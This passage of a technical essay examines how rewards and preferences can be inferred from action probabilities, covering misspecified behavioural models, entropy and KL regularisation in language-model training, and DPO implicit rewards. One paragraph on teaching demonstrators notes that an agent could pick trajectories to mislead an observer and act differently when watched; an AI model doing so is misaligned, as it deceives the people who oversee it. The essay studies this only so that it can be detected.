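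The approach also works for some doctors who make poor decisions, such as a busy doctor who looks only at blood pressure and heart rate but makes the best decision possible with those. If the observer knows which information the doctor uses, the same formula applies with an adjusted measure of risk. If not, the observer can still find c under some further conditions, but the number of decisions needed grows like 1/ε² instead of 1/ε.

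Laidlaw and Russell suggest testing for discrimination with their method by estimating c separately for patients with and without insurance. A difference in c would mean that doctors applied different standards to patients with the same risk. Comparing how often doctors treat the two groups would be misleading if one group were sicker.

These results are consistent with the ambiguity in the lever example because each patient gives the doctor a gamble with different odds, which the observer knows. The lever always led to the red room half the time, so the observer had one equation for two rewards. If the observer had seen the agent use many levers with different known odds, they could also have worked out the difference in reward between the red and blue rooms.

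Laidlaw and Russell also try to learn much less than a full reward function. The doctor's decisions have four possible results, but we can infer only one number, c, from the decisions. We can't tell from c whether the doctor dreads missing a heart attack or takes pride in catching one, since both would have the same effect on the decision to treat.

Laidlaw and Russell's doctor is also optimal, so without uncertainty the decisions would show only which option was better. If the doctor were soft-optimal, we could infer c from exact action probabilities even in obvious cases. With c = 0.1 and a temperature of 0.3, the doctor would treat 42 percent of the clearly healthy patients and fail to treat 5 percent of those clearly having heart attacks. The log-odds of the correct decision would be nine times as large for the sick patients as for the healthy ones, which is the ratio of the two costs.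 But no real doctor behaves like this, and Laidlaw and Russell argue that ignoring some of the evidence is a more realistic error than choosing at random when the answer is obvious.

The method still depends on the doctor and the observer agreeing about the risks, and on the doctor minimising expected loss. A doctor with c = 0.1 who thinks every risk is twice its true value will start treating patients at a true risk of 5 percent. An observer who uses the true risks will conclude that the doctor considers a missed heart attack 19 times as bad as unnecessary treatment, when the correct figure is 9.

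## What if the assumed link between preference and probability is wrong?

An observer who assumes the wrong behavioural model can infer the wrong reward function, even from exact action probabilities. A wrong temperature does little harm if it is wrong by the same factor everywhere, because it only changes the scale of the inferred rewards. Other mistakes can reverse the agent's apparent preferences. The observer can't detect these mistakes from how well the model fits, because any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability is soft-optimal for some reward function.

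### Which errors a behavioural model tolerates

Skalse and Abate work out which mistakes about this link are harmless. In their framework, one behavioural model turns the agent's reward function into its policy, but the observer assumes a different one. The observer then picks any reward function that would produce the agent's policy under the assumed model. The mistake is harmless if the reward function the observer picks is always equivalent to the true one, whatever that is, and two other conditions hold. Every policy the agent might have must be possible under the assumed model, and the observer must also get an equivalent reward function when the assumed model is correct.

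Two reward functions can be considered equivalent if they have the same optimal policies or, under a stricter standard, if they rank all policies in the same order.

| Assumed model | Errors tolerated under the looser standard | Errors tolerated under the stricter standard |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | None |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any, if the agent takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often | A wrong temperature |
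| Soft-optimal | Some, but they have no simple description | A wrong temperature |

These conditions are both necessary and sufficient, so any other error can mislead the observer. Agents with different reward functions may have different temperatures, but each agent's temperature must be the same in every state.

The optimal model is not robust to any misspecification because an optimal policy shows only which actions are best, and the observer needs all of that information to find the optimal policies. A Boltzmann-rational policy also shows how much better the best action is than the others, and the observer can get that wrong without misidentifying the best action.

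An observer who mistakes an epsilon-greedy agent for a Boltzmann-rational one will still identify the best action, but will wrongly conclude that all the others are equally good.

Confusing the Boltzmann-rational and soft-optimal models is worse. Suppose the left-hand room in the maze has two doors, each leading to a payment of 9.5. Going left is worth 8.55 in ordinary terms, less than the 9 for going straight. But a soft-optimal agent with a temperature of 2 also values having a choice between the doors, so it goes left with probability 0.55 and straight with probability 0.37. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality will wrongly conclude that left is the better route.

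### Small errors in the discount factor or the policy

None of the three models is robust to even a small error in the discount factor, unless the agent's actions don't affect which state it reaches next. Skalse and Abate prove this for every behavioural model that potential shaping leaves unchanged. The result holds because shaping cancels only at the discount factor used to calculate it. They prove the same for errors in the transition probabilities, which the previous section covered.

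At the junction with rooms A and B, the agent went left with probability 0.8 at a temperature of 1. If its discount factor is 0.9, a difference in reward per step between the rooms is multiplied by 9 when the agent compares left with right. An observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.89 will multiply it by 8.09. Under this assumption, one reward function that fits the policy gives 82.3 more for turning left than for turning right, and 10 less per step in room A than in room B. At the true discount factor, the same reward function makes left worth 7.7 less than right, so an agent with that reward function would almost never go left.

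This failure requires enormous rewards that nearly cancel. If the observer knows that both turns give the same reward, only the difference in reward between the rooms is left to infer. The observer will estimate this difference as 0.171 instead of 0.154, an error of 11 percent, but will still identify the preferred room correctly.

Skalse and Abate show that a rule for choosing among the fitting reward functions, such as always taking the smallest, can't solve the problem under either standard of equivalence. Such a rule gives the same answer for every true reward function that produces the same policy, so it can be right for all of them only if they are all equivalent. The restriction that helped at the junction applied to the true rewards as well as the inferred ones.

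People may not have a single discount factor. Much research in psychology suggests that they discount hyperbolically, so the value of a reward falls steeply at first as the delay grows, then more slowly. All three standard models instead assume a constant discount rate.

Small errors in the policy, such as those from estimating it or from a slightly wrong behavioural model, can also lead to a very wrong inferred reward function. An assumed model prevents this only if very different reward functions always lead to clearly different policies. Skalse and Abate prove that no continuous behavioural model has this property, and both the Boltzmann-rational and soft-optimal models are continuous.

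The problem arises when the agent is nearly indifferent between actions. Given two actions, an agent with a temperature of 1 takes the first with probability 0.5025 if it is worth 0.01 more than the second, and 0.4975 if it is worth 0.01 less. These two reward functions rank all policies in opposite orders, but an error of 0.005 in the policy is enough to mistake one for the other. Skalse and Abate point out that their proof depends on rewards close to zero, which an observer might reasonably rule out. If the two actions differed in value by at least 1, the probability of taking the first would be at least 0.73 or at most 0.27, and only a large error could reverse the inferred preference.

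These theorems describe the worst case. Skalse and Abate also cite experiments by Chan, Critch and Dragan in which wrong behavioural models led to large errors in the inferred reward, but better models reduced the errors.

### Opposite rewards behind the same behaviour

Since no behavioural model of a person will be exactly right, an observer might try to infer the model along with the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that behaviour alone can't separate the two. They describe an agent as a reward function paired with a *planner*, a rule that turns reward functions into policies. Many different pairs produce the same policy.

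In the familiar pair of planner and reward function for the maze, the rooms give rewards of 10, 20 or nothing, and 5, and the planner seeks high reward. A second pair negates every reward and uses a planner that reverses the sign of its reward function before planning. Going left is now worth −9 and going right −6, but this agent seeks low reward, so it again goes left with probability 0.45 and right with probability 0.10. The two agents will still behave identically if someone reroutes the passages, so watching an agent in more environments can't reduce this ambiguity, though it can reduce the ambiguity from potential shaping.

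Helping the agent requires knowing which pair is correct. A designer who believed the second pair would rebuild the maze so that every passage led to an empty room or a penalty, which is the worst outcome for an agent described by the first pair.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that even a reasonable preference for simplicity can't distinguish the true pair from others that would lead to very bad decisions. Such a preference would count against the second pair, which contains two unnecessary changes of sign, but some rivals are very simple once one has a description of the policy. In one, the agent looks no further than its next action and gets a reward of λ log π(a | s) for it. In another, the agent has no preferences, and its planner produces the same policy whatever the reward.

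The true pair for a person may be more complicated than these because it has to specify which of her actions are mistakes. Suppose she often eats a second slice of cake. She may want it, or she may want to stop at one and lack the self-control. Her policy is the same either way, so an account of whether she wants the second slice must include information that a description of her policy leaves out.

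One reply is that the true pair may be just as simple as its rivals. If her behaviour comes from a planner and a reward, the shortest description of her policy may be a description of those two things. The rival pairs would then have to contain the same information in another form, and would be slightly longer. This is possible, but it would give the true pair only a small advantage, and nobody knows the shortest description of a person's behaviour.

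Another reply is that the argument would count equally against physics, because physicists explain what they see by laws together with starting conditions, and one could invent strange combinations of those too. But physicists can keep the laws fixed and vary the starting conditions in an experiment. An observer could try something similar by paying a person to do different tasks and seeing how her behaviour changes with the payment. That would reveal her planner only if the observer had already assumed that she wants the money.

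An agent that seeks its own lowest reward is also not necessarily absurd, because opposite goals can fit the same sensible behaviour if the person's beliefs differ too. A poker player who calls a bet may think she has the better hand and want to win, or she may think she has the worse hand and want to lose, in the hope of putting her opponent in a good mood. Asking her may not help, since poker players have good reasons to lie.

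Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs *normative assumptions* about what counts as a preference or a mistake, because observations alone can't settle this. They think simple ones would help. For example, assuming that the agent seeks reward rules out the reversed pair, though it doesn't determine how much of the agent's remaining randomness is error.

### When the temperature differs between states

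So far the temperature has been the same in every state, but people's choices may be noisier in some situations than in others. In *Weighted Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bui, Mai and Jaillet (2022) give the example of taxi drivers looking for customers. Drivers may choose more carefully in some parts of a city than in others, depending on the profit available or the density of the streets.

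Their method replaces the single temperature λ with a weight μ(s) for each state, which multiplies the entropy bonus there. The best policy is then

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp\left(Q(s,a)/\mu(s)\right)}{\sum_b \exp\left(Q(s,b)/\mu(s)\right)}$$

where Q counts the weighted entropy of later choices. They fit a reward function first, then adjust the reward and the weights together to make the recorded actions as probable as possible.

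A nearly even split may now reflect a strong preference. Suppose a driver turns towards the centre at one crossing with probability 0.55, so the log-odds are 0.20. The difference in value between the two turns is the log-odds multiplied by the weight at that crossing. If the weight is 2, turning towards the centre is worth 0.4 more than the alternative, and if the weight is 50, it is worth 10 more. If the split is exactly even, the two options are still worth the same, whatever the weight.

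The extra flexibility makes the reward less identifiable. The derivation for a single temperature still works, and gives

$$r(s,a) = \mu(s) \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[v(s')\bigr]$$

for any state values v and any positive weights μ. In a maze of 100 squares with four moves each, the observer now has to find 400 rewards and 100 weights from 300 independent probabilities. The observer can still rank the actions within each state, and can compare the gaps between three or more actions there. But log-odds no longer show whether a preference in one state is stronger than a preference in another.

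Bui and colleagues limit this freedom by making the weights depend on features of the state. They report that their approach outperformed earlier algorithms on both human and simulated demonstrations. However, a larger reward difference with a larger weight can produce the same probabilities, so a closer match to behaviour doesn't show that the method has separated reward from noise correctly.

The weights also lead the modelled driver to take detours to places where he chooses badly, which makes little sense if the randomness represents error. At a crossing with two equally good roads and a weight of 20, for example, he earns an entropy bonus of 20 × ln 2, or about 13.9. Subtracting μ(s) times the logarithm of the number of actions from the reward in each state would remove this attraction, because choosing completely at random would then earn no bonus.

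Boltzmann-rational agents don't have this attraction, because they ignore their own future randomness. Even if their temperature varies by state, they take the best action most often in every state. The result in the table above implies that an observer who wrongly assumes a single temperature will still find the right optimal policies, but may misjudge how bad the other policies are.

### Agents that act to inform an observer

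An agent may also choose an action because of what someone watching will conclude from it. A cook who is teaching a beginner to prepare chicken may wash her hands more conspicuously than she would when cooking alone. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, model the difference. An observer sees a trajectory j and uses Bayes' rule to work out the probability of each reward function R, assuming that the demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational and just doing the task. The demonstrator anticipates this and chooses trajectories with probability

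$$P_{\text{show}}(j \mid R) = \frac{P_{\text{observer}}(R \mid j)^{\alpha}}{\sum_{j'} P_{\text{observer}}(R \mid j')^{\alpha}}$$

where α measures how strongly the demonstrator favours informative trajectories.

A demonstrator who is trying to teach an observer can appear to prefer one of two options they value equally. Suppose they can reach a goal by crossing either a white tile or an orange one. The demonstrator knows that both tiles are safe. The observer knows that the white tile is safe but thinks there is a 50 percent chance that crossing the orange one carries a penalty of 2. With a temperature of 1, someone just doing the task would cross each tile half the time. If the orange tile carried the penalty, they would cross it only 12 percent of the time. Seeing someone cross the orange tile therefore raises the observer's probability that it is safe from 0.5 to 0.81, while seeing them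 cross the white tile lowers it to 0.36.

The demonstrator crosses the orange tile 69 percent of the time when α is 1 and 98 percent of the time when α is 5. Someone who knew the policy but not its purpose would conclude that the orange tile was worth 0.8 more than the white one in the first case and 4.0 more in the second, although the demonstrator doesn't care which tile she crosses.

Ho and colleagues found this kind of behaviour in people. In their first experiment, 59 people moved through a grid with three possible goals. Some earned a bonus for reaching the right goal, and others for showing a partner where it was. For one goal, going right first looked like heading for a different goal, so going up first was more informative. On the two goals where the route made a difference, people showing a partner the goal took the more informative route on an average of 1.82 out of three trials,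 compared with 1.05 for the others.

In the second experiment, 58 people crossed a grid where they lost points for stepping on tiles of some colours. People who were just doing the task took efficient routes, while those who were demonstrating it made detours across safe coloured tiles and sometimes went back and forth between two safe colours. A standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm learned the rewards better from the demonstrations, even though it assumed that the demonstrators were only doing the task, because the detours gave it evidence about tiles that an efficient route would have missed. The algorithm can still overestimate the strength of preferences, as in the example with two tiles.

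An agent could also act to mislead. If α is negative, the same formula favours trajectories that make the observer doubt the true reward function. One way to detect either behaviour is to compare the agent's action probabilities when it has reason to think someone is watching with those when it doesn't.

### What an observer can test

An observer can test a behavioural model when the policy provides more numbers than the model has unknowns. Suppose an agent faces one of three choices in each run: an apple or nothing, a pear or nothing, or an apple or a pear. The run ends after that choice. If each fruit has a fixed value, the observer has three log-odds and only two unknowns, the values of the fruits in units of the temperature. The log-odds of the first two choices therefore predict those of the third.

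| Agent | Apple over nothing | Pear over nothing | Apple over pear | Predicted apple over pear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft-optimal | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Epsilon-greedy, prefers apples | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Noisier when comparing fruit | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.73 |

The second and third agents fail the test. With exact probabilities, even a small mismatch counts against the model, because there is no sampling error to explain it. But the mismatch doesn't show which assumption is wrong. The agent's noise may not follow the softmax formula, or the agent may value a pear more when the alternative is an apple.

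If the observer lets each choice have its own temperature, the third agent's choices fit the model, with a temperature 4.9 times as high for comparing fruit as for the other choices. But so would the choices of any other agent that preferred apples to pears. The observer would need to see many more choices, or know the stakes, before the data could contradict such a model.

An observer can also test the soft-optimal model by changing the environment. Closing a passage in the maze is a good test if the agent knows about the change, because all the reward functions that fit the old policy lead to the same prediction. Rerouting a passage is a weaker test because those reward functions lead to different predictions, so a wrong prediction may mean only that the observer chose the wrong reward function.

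An observer can also test for a constant temperature by multiplying every payment by the same factor. If the temperature is constant and the agent values payments in proportion to their size, doubling them should double the log-odds. In the lottery experiments described earlier, half of the students still varied their answers to one hard question when the stakes were ten times higher, which suggests that people's randomness does not follow this rule.

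Requiring the reward to be simple is another way to make a model testable. In the maze of 100 squares, a policy gives 300 log-odds. If a reward in a single square explains all of them, that is strong evidence for the model, because an arbitrary set of probabilities would almost never fit such a simple reward.

The coherence measure described earlier for toy environments applies a similar idea to policies that take one action in each state. It compares optimising a random reward function with picking actions at random. In the basic version, *uniform reward sampling*, every transition gets a random reward between −1 and 1. A second version favours simple reward functions by giving rewards to only some transitions, with how many also chosen at random.

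It is hard to calculate directly how likely a policy is to arise from optimising a reward or from random choices, so the measure uses a classifier trained to tell the two kinds of policy apart. Given equal numbers of each kind, if the classifier assigns probability p to a policy having come from optimising a reward, the policy's coherence is p/(1 − p). A policy with p = 0.8 therefore has a coherence of 4.

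The experiment used 10,000 small deterministic environments, each with ten states and four actions, including one that let the agent stay in place. The best single clue was how many states the policy chose to stay in, followed by the number of onward routes from the states it visited. Adding more clues improved accuracy by only one to four percentage points, and a neural network did little better than a simple logistic regression.

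A follow-up used Taxi, a simulated task in which a policy controls a taxi that picks up and delivers a passenger. The classifier learned to distinguish 50 policies trained on rewards only at the end of a run from 50 trained on rewards for every transition. Randomly changing 70 or 80 actions in good policies lowered their scores, as one would hope. But training ordinary Taxi policies for more than about 10,000 runs also lowered their scores. The policies in the classifier's training set had trained for only 1,000 runs, so it may have learned to recognise signs of short training as well as signs of a simple goal.

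Even a perfect classifier would not rule out the reversed pair. A random draw between −1 and 1 is as likely to produce a reward function as its exact opposite, so a policy that maximizes some reward is as coherent as one that minimizes it.

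## Do the probabilities of trained neural networks track preferences?

A trained network's action probabilities track reward only if training pushes them towards a known function of reward and continues until they get close to it. Training with an entropy bonus pushes them towards such a function because its target is a soft-optimal policy. Plain policy-gradient training doesn't, so the log-odds it produces also depend on the network's starting weights, on chance and on when training stopped.

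Developers often penalise a language model during training if its probabilities differ from those of an earlier version, so an observer has to compare the two sets of probabilities to infer its preferences.

### Training on two actions

A policy network computes a number called a *logit* for each action, and the softmax formula turns the logits into probabilities. The log-odds between two actions are the difference between their logits. *Policy-gradient* training adjusts the network in the direction that raises the average reward fastest.

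Suppose one action pays 1 and another pays 0.5. Let p be the probability of the better action and x its log-odds over the worse one. If training follows the exact gradient in small steps, x changes at the rate

$$\text{plain: } \frac{dx}{dt} = 2p(1-p)\,(0.5) \qquad\qquad \text{with an entropy bonus: } \frac{dx}{dt} = 2p(1-p)\,(0.5 - \lambda x)$$

where t is the amount of training, measured as the number of updates times the size of each step. The plain rate is always positive, so the log-odds never stop growing. With the bonus, they stop when λx equals 0.5, the true difference in reward. The table gives the log-odds when λ is 0.25, for networks that start out taking the better action with probability 0.5 or 0.1.

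| Amount of training | Plain, from 0.5 | Plain, from 0.1 | Entropy bonus, from 0.5 | Entropy bonus, from 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.86 | −0.78 | 1.30 | 0.36 |
| 100 | 4.51 | 4.36 | 2.00 | 1.99 |
| 1,000 | 6.89 | 6.88 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

After 100 units of training, an observer who multiplies the entropy-trained network's log-odds by 0.25 gets the correct reward gap of 0.5. For the plain network that started at 0.5, the same calculation gives successive estimates of 0.47, 1.13 and 1.72, although the rewards never changed. The plain network that started at 0.1 still gives the worse action a higher probability after 10 units. If both actions had the same reward, plain training would leave a split of 0.9 to 0.1 unchanged, while the entropy bonus would move it to an even split.

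Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, extend the plain calculation to any number of outcomes. The log-odds of one outcome over another grow at the rate p₁a₁ − p₂a₂, where the *advantage* a is an outcome's reward minus the policy's current average reward. Because the advantage is multiplied by the probability, training favours outcomes that are already likely. Suppose three actions have rewards of 1, 1 and 0, and the policy starts with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The first two actions both have an advantage of 0.2, but the log-odds of the first over the second grow at a rate of 0.10 − 0.06 = 0.04, so the policy increasingly favours the first although the two have equal rewards.

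Training can also favor a worse action for a while. If the rewards are 1, 0.9 and 0 and the starting probabilities are 0.01, 0.50 and 0.49, the second action's probability initially grows faster than the first's. With exact gradients, the best action would eventually become the most probable, but engineers may stop training long before then, and a network that learns from samples may hardly ever try the best action.

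Sinha and colleagues overstate their result when they call this kind of collapse inevitable and independent of entropy regularisation. Their theorem assumes that training maximises only expected reward. An entropy bonus changes the objective, and in the two-action example it stops the growth. If all outcomes give the same reward, every advantage is zero and exact training does not change the policy.

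In *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*, Turner and Einhorn work through the same two rewards with sampled actions. A model completes "We had a" with "wedding", for a reward of 1, or "party", for a reward of 0.5. After each completion, training subtracts the latest estimate of the situation's value from the reward and adds the difference to the chosen word's logit. If the model samples "wedding", "party", "party" and "wedding", the probability of "wedding" rises from 0.50 to 0.73, 0.82, 0.82 and 0.88, and it approaches 1 as training continues.

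They attribute the collapse to the estimate, which swings between 1 and 0.5. They propose comparing each reward with an estimate for the chosen word instead. Each word then adds only a finite amount to its logit, and the probability of "wedding" stops at 0.62. One reader replied that these swings don't cause the collapse. The exact calculation supports this objection, since it uses no estimates and the log-odds still grow without limit.

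The proposed rule gave less clear results when Einhorn trained a small network to play a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. The policies stayed mixed, but they varied between trials and may have been drifting towards equal probabilities for both actions regardless of the payoffs.

*Q-learning* avoids some of these problems because it trains a network's outputs to predict rewards. *Examining Policy Entropy of Reinforcement Learning Agents for Personalization Tasks* (Dereventsov, Starnes and Webster, 2022) compared it with a policy-gradient method for recognising handwritten digits, with a reward of 1 for a correct label and 0 otherwise. Both programs learned the task in about the same time. But for most of its training, the policy-gradient program almost never guessed 2, 7 or 8, although correct guesses of those digits earned the same reward as any others.

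The update rules explain the difference. After a correct guess, the policy gradient raises the output for that label and lowers all the others, and because the images share many pixels, this affects the guesses for other images too. Q-learning changes only the output for the guessed label, moving it towards the reward. An observer should therefore read a Q-learning program's outputs as its value estimates. Its policy is greedy, so its action probabilities reveal much less. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) applies Q-learning to a language model, training its logits to approximate action values.

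### Entropy collapse in language models

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives a probability to every possible next token. Developers now often train models on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, by rewarding correct solutions. In many of these runs, the entropy of the model's choices falls sharply. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a search agent whose entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 training steps.

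A fall in entropy could simply mean that the model has learned which tokens lead to correct answers. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested whether the fall is necessary. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a language model for mathematics, with GRPO, a method that samples several answers to each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. In one run, they added an entropy bonus whenever entropy fell below its starting level. Entropy eventually fluctuated around that level, and the model's final accuracy on problems from a mathematics competition was higher than without the bonus.

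Jin and colleagues also changed settings that don't affect which answers earn reward. By default, GRPO limits how far an update can push a token's probability up or down to about 20 percent. Raising the upper limit to 28 percent prevented the collapse and even increased entropy, while loosening the lower limit to 28 percent made the collapse worse. Making more updates from each batch of answers sped up whichever change was already happening. Training on fewer problems also lowered entropy, though a model trained on about 600 problems performed about as well as one trained on 17,000. Models trained with the same rewards and similar in ability can therefore have quite different probabilities.

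Before training, the model generally gave higher probabilities to its correct answers than to its incorrect ones. After training, both probabilities were higher but the gap between them was smaller, so the log probabilities were a worse guide to what training had rewarded.

An entropy bonus strong enough to affect the policy should make the log-odds more meaningful, but the observer needs to know the bonus's coefficient to interpret them. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) compares coefficients of 0.001 and 0.005 and finds that the larger one prevents entropy collapse better and improves test results. At the soft-optimal policy, the same difference in reward would produce log-odds five times as large with the smaller coefficient.

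*Long-MDR* (2026) trains agents on research tasks of more than 75 steps and changes the entropy bonus coefficient during the run. When entropy falls sharply while reward is still below what the agent could achieve, training returns to an earlier checkpoint and continues with a stronger bonus. No single temperature applies to the whole run, so an observer would have to use the last one and check that training had converged at that temperature.

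### Comparing a model with its reference

Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually starts from a model that can already write reasonable answers, the *reference model*. Training then maximises the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the reference:

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,R(y) \;-\; \lambda \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

Here y is a complete answer to a given prompt, R(y) is its reward, and λ (usually written β in papers on language models) is the weight of the penalty. The second sum is the *KL divergence* between the two models, which is zero when they are identical.

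As with an entropy bonus, the gain in reward from shifting a little probability from answer b to answer a must equal the increase in the penalty at the best policy, which gives

$$R(a) - R(b) = \lambda\left[\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi(b)} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)}\right]$$

The difference in reward is the temperature times the *change* in log-odds. If the reference gives every answer the same probability, its log-odds are zero and the penalty acts as an ordinary entropy bonus, as *Behavior Priors for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out. The table gives examples for λ = 0.1.

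| Reference model | Trained model | Change in log-odds of the first answer | Which answer earned more reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.5 / 0.5 | −2.20 | The second, by 0.22 |
| 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.9 / 0.1 | 0 | Neither |
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.9 / 0.1 | 2.20 | The first, by 0.22 |
| 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.99 / 0.01 | 2.40 | The first, by 0.24 |

In the first row, the model started with a much higher probability on the first answer, and only a higher reward for the second could have brought it to an even split, so the split doesn't indicate indifference. In the second row, the model gives the first answer a much higher probability even though training didn't reward that answer more than the second.

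One could also count the reference's tendencies among the model's preferences, since the penalty is equivalent to an entropy bonus plus a reward of λ log π_ref for each answer. Then the model in the first row is indifferent, because the second answer's extra reward exactly cancels the penalty for departing from the reference. The change in log-odds measures the preference that training added, while the trained model's log-odds also include the reference's tendencies, which reflect things like how common a phrase was in its training text.

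Researchers disagree about whether the penalty prevents collapse. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the best policy gives some probability to every answer the reference model could produce, and concludes that the policy can't collapse. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) shows why this does little to prevent collapse. With λ at 0.001, a difference in reward of 0.01 multiplies the odds between two answers by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, so a near-certain choice may reflect a trivial difference in reward. And if two correct answers earn the same reward, they keep the odds they had in the reference model, however small the penalty.

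GX-Chen and colleagues correct this by raising the reward of good answers that the reference rarely gives, so that all good answers end up equally likely. An observer who compares such a model with its reference will find that the rarer answers earned more adjusted reward, but this doesn't mean that anyone considered them better.

The formula for inferring preferences from probabilities depends on the training method. Sinha and colleagues propose dividing each outcome's reward by its current probability, which makes the final probabilities proportional to the rewards. Rewards of 1 and 0.5 then produce probabilities of two thirds and one third, and so do rewards of 10 and 5, so we can infer only the ratio of the rewards from the log-odds.

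The penalties in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) include the *forward* KL divergence, which averages over the reference's answers instead of the model's own. With this penalty, R(a) + λπ_ref(a)/π(a) is the same for every answer at the optimum. The move from 0.9 and 0.1 to an even split would then mean that the second answer earned 0.16 more than the first, instead of 0.22 more.

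The comparison must also use the right reference. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes ProRL, a method that periodically replaces the reference with a recent copy of the model because the penalty otherwise stops progress. Suppose the second answer's reward is 0.22 higher than the first's, and each round of training reaches the optimum. The first round moves the probabilities of the two answers from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.5 each. The second round uses the resulting model as its reference and moves them to 0.1 and 0.9. An observer who compared the final model with the original would infer a reward difference of 0.44, twice the true value.

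Training may also end far from the optimum. The same weights determine the model's answers to every prompt, so the network may be unable to represent the best policy. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that in that case, when rewards depend only on whether an answer is correct and the penalty is small, training tends to settle on a few kinds of correct answer, even if other policies would be closer to the reference. A developer who has the reward function can check how well the formula works by plotting the change in log-odds against the known difference in reward for many pairs of answers. If training reached the optimum, the points will lie on a line through the origin with slope 1/λ.

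### Implicit rewards and token logits

*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) builds the comparison with a reference into training. The older approach first trains a reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers, then trains the language model to earn high reward. DPO assumes that people choose between two answers according to a softmax of the answers' rewards, and it replaces the difference in reward with λ times the change in log-odds relative to the reference. The developer can then train the language model directly on the choices. The *implicit reward* for an answer is λ log(π/π_ref).

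The implicit reward is only as meaningful as the raters' choices it is fitted to. If raters always pick the same answer from a pair, raising that answer's log-odds always lowers the training loss. The implicit preference therefore keeps growing for as long as training continues to fit that pair, as it did in plain policy-gradient training.

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, apply the same idea to individual tokens. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the transition is deterministic because the token is just added to the text. Without discounting, they show that for each token

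$$\lambda\log\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)} = r(s,a) + V(s') - V(s)$$

As in other deterministic environments, the totals show how complete answers to the same prompt compare, but potential shaping means that the reward could be divided among the tokens in different ways. Suppose a model earns a reward for ending its answers with "thank you", and "you" always follows "thank". The implicit reward will fall entirely on "thank", because once the model has written that word, it is certain to earn the reward.

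Rafailov and colleagues conclude that a language model is always the optimal soft Q-function for some reward. Every policy with positive probabilities is soft-optimal for some reward function, so this result isn't evidence that the model has goals. They also note that adding the same number to every logit at one position leaves the probabilities unchanged, though it changes the inferred rewards. For example, adding 5 to every logit at the position right after "thank" lowers the inferred reward for "thank" by 5 and raises the reward for whichever token comes next by 5. Their experiments give some support to using the implicit reward as a guide to quality, because searching for answers with high likelihood under a DPO-trained model produced better answers than ordinary sampling.

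Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, go further and claim that any model trained to predict the next token already contains a powerful general reward model. The proof, which *LC-ERD* (2026) restates, shows that two optimisation problems have the same solutions. Next-token training looks for logits that make the training text as probable as possible under a softmax, and one form of inverse reinforcement learning looks for action values that do the same for demonstrations. The logits can therefore serve as action values, and a reward can be derived from them.

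The mathematics is correct, but *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that the argument assumes the training text consists of nearly optimal demonstrations. Much text is repetitive or mistaken, and its many authors wanted different things. A phrase can be probable because it is common, even if no one preferred it.

Adding up the rewards in a complete answer without discounting cancels the state values and gives the answer's log probability plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. Ranking answers to a prompt by this total is therefore the same as ranking them by probability. *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward* (2026) finds that training favours trivial text when it uses a model's log probabilities directly as rewards. The paper proposes comparing a specialist model with a generalist one instead, which reintroduces a reference model.

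According to *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, implicit rewards also tend to generalise worse to new kinds of text than the scores from an explicit reward model, which adds a separate output to the network. This is true even when both use the same language model, data and loss.

A model that predicts successful behaviour can also give misleading probabilities because it doesn't account for its own later choices. *Incoherence in goal-conditioned autoregressive models* (Karwowski and Douglas, 2025) gives the example of a mountain race. A ridge path forks, with one branch leading to certain success and the other to a chasm. A forest path also forks, but either branch leads to success three times in four. Suppose a model learns from runners who choose at random and is then asked to act like one who succeeded. Half of the runners on the ridge succeed, compared with three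 quarters in the forest, so the model picks the ridge with probability 0.4 and the forest with probability 0.6.

The ridge is the better choice for the model because the model would always take the safe branch there, but an observer would conclude from the action probabilities that it slightly prefers the forest. Retraining the model on its own successful runs gradually corrects this mismatch, raising the probability of taking the ridge to 0.47 after one round and 0.54 after two. Karwowski and Douglas prove that, in deterministic environments, such retraining has the same effect as lowering the temperature.

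### Recovering a known reward from a language model

Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, tested whether inverse reinforcement learning could recover a reward they had used in training. They trained two small Pythia language models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to write less toxic text, using a toxicity classifier to provide the reward. They then tried to reconstruct the reward from sampled text, without using the models' probabilities.

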